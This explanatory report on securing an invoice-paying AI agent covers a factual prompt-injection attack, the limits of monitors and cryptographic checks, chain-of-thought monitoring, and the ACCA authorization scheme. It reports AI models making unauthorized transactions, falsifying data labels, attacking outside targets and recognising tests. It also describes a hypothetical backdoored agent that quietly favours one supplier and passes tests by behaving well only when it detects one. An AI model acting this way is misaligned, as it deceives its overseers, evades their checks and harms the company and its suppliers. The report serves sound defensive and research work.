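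Many models are now trained to ignore instructions in outside text, but Louck and colleagues tested an attack that is harder to filter because it contains only a factual claim about stock. It succeeded on all seventeen Google models they tried and on three unrelated agent frameworks. They also tried two models from other companies, and on one of these the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Neither price nor capability predicted which models would resist, and a buyer has no way to specify or verify resistance. A judge that read the same listing would have the same grounds for choosing the more expensive paper.

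Neither test measured how often a model refuses legitimate requests. The nearest figure that Uchibeke reports is for ceLLMate, a system that confines agents that use a web browser. Leading models predicted the right policy for it with more than 94% accuracy, but that figure doesn't separate policies that were too strict from those that were too loose. A judge that was wrong about 5% of bills would misjudge two of the invoice agent's forty each day. Ana could tolerate two wrongly held bills more easily than two wrongly paid ones.

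Task Shield costs little for a small company. Louck and colleagues estimate about one dollar per thousand requests, or roughly twelve cents a day for the invoice agent's 120 calls. They consider such checks too slow and expensive for a payment gateway, which handles far more traffic. Uchibeke estimates that a model takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to screen one call. He adds that a model set to give the same answer every time still doesn't apply a fixed rule, because its boundary between allowed and blocked calls is learned, and an attacker can change the result by rewording a request.

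The safest arrangement lets the judge hold a payment for Ana but never approve one that the company's rules forbid. If the judge is wrong, it can delay a payment or fail to stop one, but it cannot give the agent new authority.

### What a monitor can enforce

All these schemes rely on a monitor that checks the agent's requests and can refuse them. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules such a monitor can enforce. Schneider's monitor observes the steps of one run of a program as they happen and can halt the program before its next step. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

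These limits restrict which rules the monitor can enforce. The monitor must be able to judge each run separately, and any breach must become visible after a finite number of steps. A later step must not be able to make up for an earlier breach, because the monitor has to decide at once whether to halt. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each one requires that some bad event never happens.

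"Do not pay an account outside the register" is a safety property, because the bad event is a particular request that the monitor can detect and refuse. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. The rule that the invoice agent must fetch an order before it pays works the same way.

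"Every genuine bill gets paid eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent might still pay later. Adding a thirty-day deadline makes it one, but halting the agent would not get the bill paid. Schneider notes that rules tied to real time can be unenforceable because a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "An outsider's email must not influence which order the agent pays" for another reason. Influence means that a different email would have led to a different choice, and a single run doesn't show what would have happened with a different email. Schneider makes the same point about information flow in general. In practice, a monitor enforces a stricter rule that it can check within one run, as CaMeL does when its policy accepts account numbers only from the register. A stricter rule also forbids some harmless runs, and in the extreme case a rule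 could prevent every bad event by forbidding everything.

Schneider's limit is slightly looser for monitors that can do more than halt a program. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. A payment service with this power could hold each request until the warehouse recorded a delivery, then release it. Such a monitor still observes only one run at a time.

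Neither kind of monitor can check the rule "Do not mean harm" if it sees only the agent's actions. For example, two agents might read the same messages, fetch the same orders and match the same unnumbered bill to a Northfield Packaging order. The first does so because that order looks like the best fit, and the second because it favours the company. Their visible actions are identical, so any such monitor must treat them alike. Keeping a longer history wouldn't help, because the histories are identical too.

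The conclusion depends on what counts as a visible step. In Schneider's mathematics, a step can be anything from a single memory access to a whole operation. If an instrument could reliably report an agent's aims, each report would be a step, and "halt the agent when its aim is harmful" would be an ordinary safety property. Tool calls don't provide such reports. Schneider also leaves out methods that analyse a program before it runs, which can sometimes be used to draw conclusions about everything it might do.

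### Why a cryptographic proof does not settle it

Otsuka and colleagues call it a "category error" to assume that correct cryptography implies a correct decision. In their example, an attacker's instructions take over an agent, which then copies sensitive data out of a database. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can establish that the agent was allowed to read the database, but not why it did so.

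Every cryptographic proof needs an exact statement to prove, such as "the holder of this key signed these bytes" or "this payment is at most 5,000 euros". To make "this agent is trying to serve Ana" exact enough to prove, someone would have to turn it into a condition on the model's numbers or outputs that is true of loyal agents and false of disloyal ones, and nobody has done that.

SVIP comes closest to checking what happens inside the model. It converts the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes between input and output, into a signal that outsiders can verify. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the signal shows that the hidden states are consistent with the model's claimed identity. It doesn't show that the reasoning behind them is uncorrupted, so a genuine model following an attacker's instructions would pass.

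They leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent, and suggest research on extending SVIP to do so. The obstacle seems to be the lack of a definition of intent more than the cryptography. If researchers found a calculation on hidden states that reliably detected harmful aims, a proof of inference could show that somebody had run it and what the result was, but the result would be only as reliable as the calculation. Until such a calculation exists, a product advertised as cryptographically verifying intent can verify a declaration, a user's mandate or a computation, but not an aim.

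### If every harmful act could be listed

Perhaps the company doesn't need to know the agent's motive. A bank limits what one cashier can pay out without a colleague's approval, and the limit works whether or not the cashier is honest. If the company could describe every harmful act in advance, it could forbid them all, and the agent's motive wouldn't matter. Uchibeke takes a similar position, calling the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem".

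A rule against unlisted accounts stops a thief, a confused model and a hostile one equally well, and the monitor doesn't have to be more capable than the agent. Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so the company can add a rule after each incident without weakening the earlier ones. Uchibeke reports that PCAS, a system that checks agents against formal rules, raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the runs it monitored. According to Louck and colleagues, AP2's security document likewise relies on constraints to limit the damage from prompt injection, which it calls "infeasible" to prevent.

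The rules are hard to write. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every method, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. For the company, "paying" would have to include refunds, direct debits, gift vouchers and any edit to the register that changes where a later payment goes.

Suppose the company manages all that. The invoice agent can pay only registered accounts, only against open orders and only up to its limits. Suppose also that somebody tampered with the model's training, so that its operative goal is to win business for Northfield Packaging at the expense of Northfield Paper. It could do the following without breaking a rule:

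- When a bill could match an order from either company, it picks the packaging order.
- It pays Northfield Packaging the day a bill arrives, and Northfield Paper so late that the supplier charges a fee.
- In its notes to Ana, it describes small discrepancies in the paper supplier's bills as worrying and similar ones in the packaging supplier's bills as routine.

Each payment meets every condition, and each note describes a real discrepancy. After a year, Ana may well decide to drop Northfield Paper. She would make that decision herself, and nothing in the payment log would look wrong.

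The company could add rules that bills are paid in order of due date and that every ambiguous match goes to Ana. The payment service could enforce the first, and both are enforceable and probably worth having, but each takes a decision away from the agent, and the company uses an agent to make some decisions. The notes are the hardest part to control, because Ana needs the agent to tell her when something looks doubtful, and no monitor can test whether a description is fair.

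The argument from complete rules holds when a single act contains the harm, such as a payment to a stranger. Rules can also cap losses that the company can count, such as total payments in a day. The argument fails when the harm comes from a pattern of choices that the job requires someone to make. The factual attack that Louck and colleagues measured is a small example, because a more expensive product is harmful only if the buyer would have preferred the cheaper one.

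For an agent that only queues payments, the remaining risk may be small enough to accept. If the company also let the agent recommend which suppliers to keep, most of the agent's influence would come from its advice, and the company could write few enforceable rules about that.

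## Can anything show what an agent is trying to do, and where does identity fit?

A payment log cannot show whether the invoice agent matched a bill to the Northfield Packaging order by mistake or because it was trying to favour that company. Researchers look for evidence of an agent's goals in the reasoning the model writes before it acts, its behaviour in tests, and its internal activity.

### Reading the written reasoning

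Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, mainly because this improves the answers. A second model can read this text and flag signs of a bad aim. If the invoice agent wrote that a bill probably came from Northfield Paper but that it would pay Northfield Packaging anyway, the company would have much better evidence of its intent than any log entry could provide.

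OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, explains when it matters most to read an agent's reasoning. A monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action without it. Subtler behaviour is harder to judge from actions alone, because an agent that deliberately does a task badly may act the same way as one that lacks the ability.

OpenAI measured how much a monitor can detect by having Astra perform a task and asking a second model about what Astra did, such as whether a hint planted in the task changed Astra's answer. The researchers compared the second model's answer with the truth. They repeated this with three kinds of material.

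| What the monitor reads | Its accuracy on Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

OpenAI uses the last arrangement to monitor Astra in practice. It attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes almost empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the reasoning was longer. It did not close in two tests, because the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. The invoice agent's favouritism could look similar, with a plausible reason given for every payment to Northfield Packaging.

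Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer a setting that turns reasoning off, but a model may not need to write any reasoning for a decision as small as choosing between two purchase orders.

OpenAI also measured how often models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, because reasoning is less trustworthy as evidence if a model can shape it at will. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its concerns about Astra rest largely on tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection.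 That caveat does not apply to the declines in the table, which OpenAI measured without such an instruction.

Monitoring requires more than having the text of a model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each, so that people can see which one failed first. One condition is that the reasoning exists as text and is necessary for complex work. Some experimental models do not meet this condition because they reason in internal numbers instead of words.

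*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that deployed models rarely misbehave on demand, so researchers testing monitors often plant the misbehaviour, and a planted flaw may not resemble a real one. A company should therefore be cautious about applying a published detection rate to its own agent. A monitor's alert is a good reason to investigate, but in late 2026 the absence of an alert is weak evidence that an agent's goal is harmless, and that evidence is weaker for Astra than for the model before it.

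### Testing the agent's behaviour

Testing an agent can reveal some things that monitoring a single run cannot. The company could run the agent on 300 old bills whose correct orders it knows, including some that fit an order from either Northfield company. It could then swap the two companies' names on otherwise identical bills and run the agent again. If the agent's choice follows the name, it is favouring one company, whatever it wrote about its reasons.

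The system card reports tests fairly close to this work, in which OpenAI put models into simulated email, sales and project-management applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. Adding a policy that explained when to ask for approval reduced the rates to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but the improvement is large.

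Results like these can depend on a single sentence in the instructions. AISI gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A test of the invoice agent therefore covers only the instructions it was tested with, and editing them may change the result.

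Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

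OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tool responses. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags where neither model showed such awareness. This is better evidence than a purpose-built scenario, but it counts only awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also judged these cases by reading the models' reasoning, which had become less informative in Astra. That could explain some of the drop in flags, although an action such as deleting cloud data would still appear in the tool calls. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent.

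*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. Recognising a test does not prove that a model would behave worse elsewhere. It can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model attacks a target only because it has correctly worked out that the target is simulated. AISI could not tell how far this explained Astra's attacks. AISI adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then acted outside their scope.

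The best available test for the invoice agent is to replay real bills in a copy of the real system. This should reveal common errors and any crude favouritism. It gives much less assurance about a goal that the model pursues only when it believes the work is real.

### Examining the model's internal activity

A probe is a small program trained to predict some property, such as whether a model is about to give a false answer, from the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers can also switch off part of this internal activity to test whether it influences the model's behaviour. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites recent studies in which probes recovered more information than the model's text revealed. In one, a probe detected bad reasoning in a model that researchers had deliberately corrupted, even though its output looked normal.

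Good evidence about a model's internals doesn't guarantee good monitoring, or vice versa. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports two studies across three openly available models. In the first, which covered security flaws in software, probes found relevant information inside the models, and switching off some of the activity changed the models' behaviour. Yet a monitor with access to the correct answer did no better on new cases than always guessing the most common outcome. In the second, which used factual questions with misleading hints from an authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals could not isolate a compact cause.

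Researchers building a probe for favouritism would need known examples of a model favouring someone, and the only reliable source is models they have trained to do it. The invoice company would also need access to the model's internal activity, which providers that rent out their models do not normally give. OpenAI lists monitoring this activity among the alternatives it is investigating. For a company choosing an agent in late 2026, evidence from inside the model is the least usable of the three kinds.

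### What identity tools add

Identity tools can carry and enforce a judgement about an agent's intent, but they can't produce one. The judgement has to come from elsewhere, such as a flag on the agent's reasoning, a test result or a probe's reading. Otsuka and colleagues put checking intent first among five gaps in agent identity that no current technology or regulation closes. But even a correct judgement is of little use unless the company can tell which agent it concerns and act on it, and identity tools help with both.

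Identity tools can tie reasoning to the copy of the agent that produced it and to what that copy did. For each payment, the program running copy 7 could sign a record containing its SPIFFE ID, a hash of the model's reasoning, the payment request and the token's identifier. If a monitor later flagged the reasoning, the company could find the payment recorded with it. The signature shows which program stored the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning reflects how the model made its choice.

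A company can only sign the reasoning its provider returns. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic has a setting that returns a model's raw reasoning, while OpenAI's reasoning models deliberately return only summaries, for safety. A company that builds on OpenAI's models can tie a summary to each payment, but has to rely on OpenAI to monitor the full text.

Identity tools can also confirm that a monitor is present. For example, the company could run the monitor as a separate workload and have SPIRE issue the monitor's SPIFFE ID only to the exact software package that the company has reviewed.

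1. The monitor sits between the agent's program and the model, so it receives the reasoning directly and the program cannot substitute a different text.
2. The model proposes a payment, and the monitor reads the reasoning that led to it.
3. If it finds nothing wrong, the monitor signs a short statement that includes a hash of the payment request.
4. The payment service accepts the payment only if the agent's token is valid and the monitor's signed statement matches the request.

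If somebody switches the monitor off, payments stop. A secure enclave could give the payment service stronger proof of which monitor is running, and of the model version too if the company runs the model itself. None of this shows how well the monitor judges payments, since a monitor that approved everything would sign equally valid statements.

OpenAI already applies a rule like this inside the company. It monitors every use of Astra with tools, sends alerts to staff who can stop the work, and paused any work that broke the rule until it complied. Attestation would let a service enforce such a rule automatically. When a monitor flags the invoice agent, the company can withhold approval of that payment, stop renewing the agent's tokens, or send a revocation signal to the services it uses.

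### Authority that depends on current evidence

These measures respond to one alert at a time. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA), proposes that an agent's authority should rise and fall with the evidence about it. Shajari is an independent researcher who has applied for patents in the area. The proposal has these main parts.

| Part | What it is | For the invoice agent |
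|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The most that the principal allows | Payments of up to 5,000 euros |
| State | Facts about the agent and its surroundings | Model version, instructions, kinds of bill |
| Evidence | Test results, monitors' reports, attestations | A test on 300 old bills |
| Claims | Statements that the evidence supports | "This agent matches bills reliably" |
| Policy | Rules that turn claims into authority | 5,000 euros with that claim, 500 without it |
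| Effective authority | What the agent may do now | Today's payment limit |
| Epoch | A counter that goes up whenever effective authority changes | 1, then 2 |

The central rule is a function with a cap:

```
effective authority = F(ceiling, state, evidence, claims, policy)
effective authority ≤ ceiling
```

Evidence counts only if it is valid and applicable. It is valid if it is genuine and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions it was gathered under still hold. A driving test passed in a car is still a genuine result after the driver moves to a lorry, but it is not enough to show that they can drive the lorry safely.

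ACCA records which evidence supports each claim and which facts that evidence assumes. When a fact changes, the software re-examines only what depends on it. Testers and monitors can supply evidence but can't grant authority, and the agent can't raise its own limit, however capable it becomes.

Besides a sum of money, effective authority can specify which actions the agent may take, how independently it may work, and which actions need a person's approval. For example, the agent might lose the right to pay but keep the right to look up orders and draft payments for Ana.

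### The model changes overnight

Suppose the company tested the invoice agent with one version of its model, and the agent has its full 5,000-euro limit under epoch 1. On Monday night the company switches to a new version.

1. The control software records the new version as a change in the agent's state.
2. The map shows that the result on the 300 old bills assumed the previous version. The result is still valid, but it is no longer applicable.
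3. No other evidence supports the claim that the agent matches bills reliably, so the claim lapses.
4. The policy lowers the limit to 500 euros and sends larger bills to Ana. The epoch advances to 2.
5. A payment of 1,840 euros, authorized on Monday afternoon, is still waiting in a queue. It carries epoch 1, so the payment service refuses it. The agent asks again, and the request now goes to Ana.
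6. On Wednesday the company repeats the test with the new version. The agent passes, the claim regains its support, the limit returns to 5,000 euros and the epoch advances to 3.

The agent's SPIFFE ID and the ceiling that Ana set stay the same throughout, and nobody edits a policy or revokes a credential. ACCA thus addresses the "identity drift" that worried Kantara, in which an agent's capabilities change while its authority doesn't. Ana has some extra work, though. If ten of the forty daily bills exceed 500 euros, she has about twenty to approve before the test is finished.

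The limit can also fall when the agent hasn't changed. If the company bought a business in Poland and began receiving bills in Polish, a test on bills in other languages would not apply to those bills. Shajari's own main example is a trading agent tested on the assumption that markets would be calm.

### How Shajari tested it

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program and connected it to a simulated broker. The scenarios changed one thing at a time.

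| What changed | What the prototype did |
|---|---|
| The agent requested a kind of trade that nobody had authorized | Refused it |
| A less-tested model replaced the original | Reduced the agent's authority (the amounts are not reported) |
| The market moved outside the tested conditions | Cut the order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders, then restored its authority when the market returned to normal |
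| The same kind of change, under a more tolerant policy | Set a limit of $5,000 and still allowed live trading |
| Somebody changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing |
| The agent used an authorization from before a cut | Refused it before the order reached the broker |

The fourth row shows that two companies with identical evidence can reach very different limits if their policies differ. The software passed all 48 trading tests. On a separate prototype for security teams, recalculating an agent's authority took about 3.6 millionths of a second, measured without any network or database.

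These results show that the prototype follows its own rules. Shajari wrote the framework, the software and the scenarios, and acknowledges that this is not independent validation. The tests also did not compare ACCA with a well-built alternative, such as short-lived tokens and a hand-written list of events that trigger a review. For one invoice agent, a login service would achieve most of the same result with a single rule that issues a token for more than 500 euros only if the latest passed test was for the current model version. ACCA might save effort in a company with hundreds of agents and many kinds of evidence, but Shajari has not yet shown that it does.

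### Where the evidence can fail

ACCA responds only to changes it detects. If the model's provider updates the model without changing its name, the limit stays at 5,000 euros and the old test still appears to apply. Attestation of the model version helps, as does a provider's commitment to keep a dated version fixed. The map also has to be complete. If nobody recorded that the test assumed a particular set of instructions, an edit to the instructions will not lower the limit.

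The evidence may be false. Shajari assumes that attackers cannot forge or suppress it, and did not test what happens if they can. An attacker could also make the agent look worse than it is. Messages written to set off the monitor could keep the agent's limit low for days, leaving suppliers unpaid. Shajari suggests requiring corroboration before an uncertain report reduces the agent's authority, but letting a proven breach reduce it immediately.

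The prototype's protection also stops at the broker. If the company's bank accepts a payment just before the limit is lowered, a new epoch cannot recover the money. Shajari also supplied each change in the scenarios directly and did not test any tool that detects bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often a real monitor would miss a change.

The most serious gap concerns the tests that restore an agent's authority. Shajari notes that an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each, so valid and applicable evidence could still overstate how well it behaves. The formal model cannot represent this. Shajari proposes a further condition, that evidence must be representative of the work the agent will do, but has not implemented it. Apollo's figures for Astra suggest that this is already a practical problem. Suppose the new version of the invoice agent's model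 favours Northfield Packaging except when the bills look like a test. It matches all 300 test bills correctly, the claim regains its support, and the payment service restores the agent's limit of 5,000 euros.
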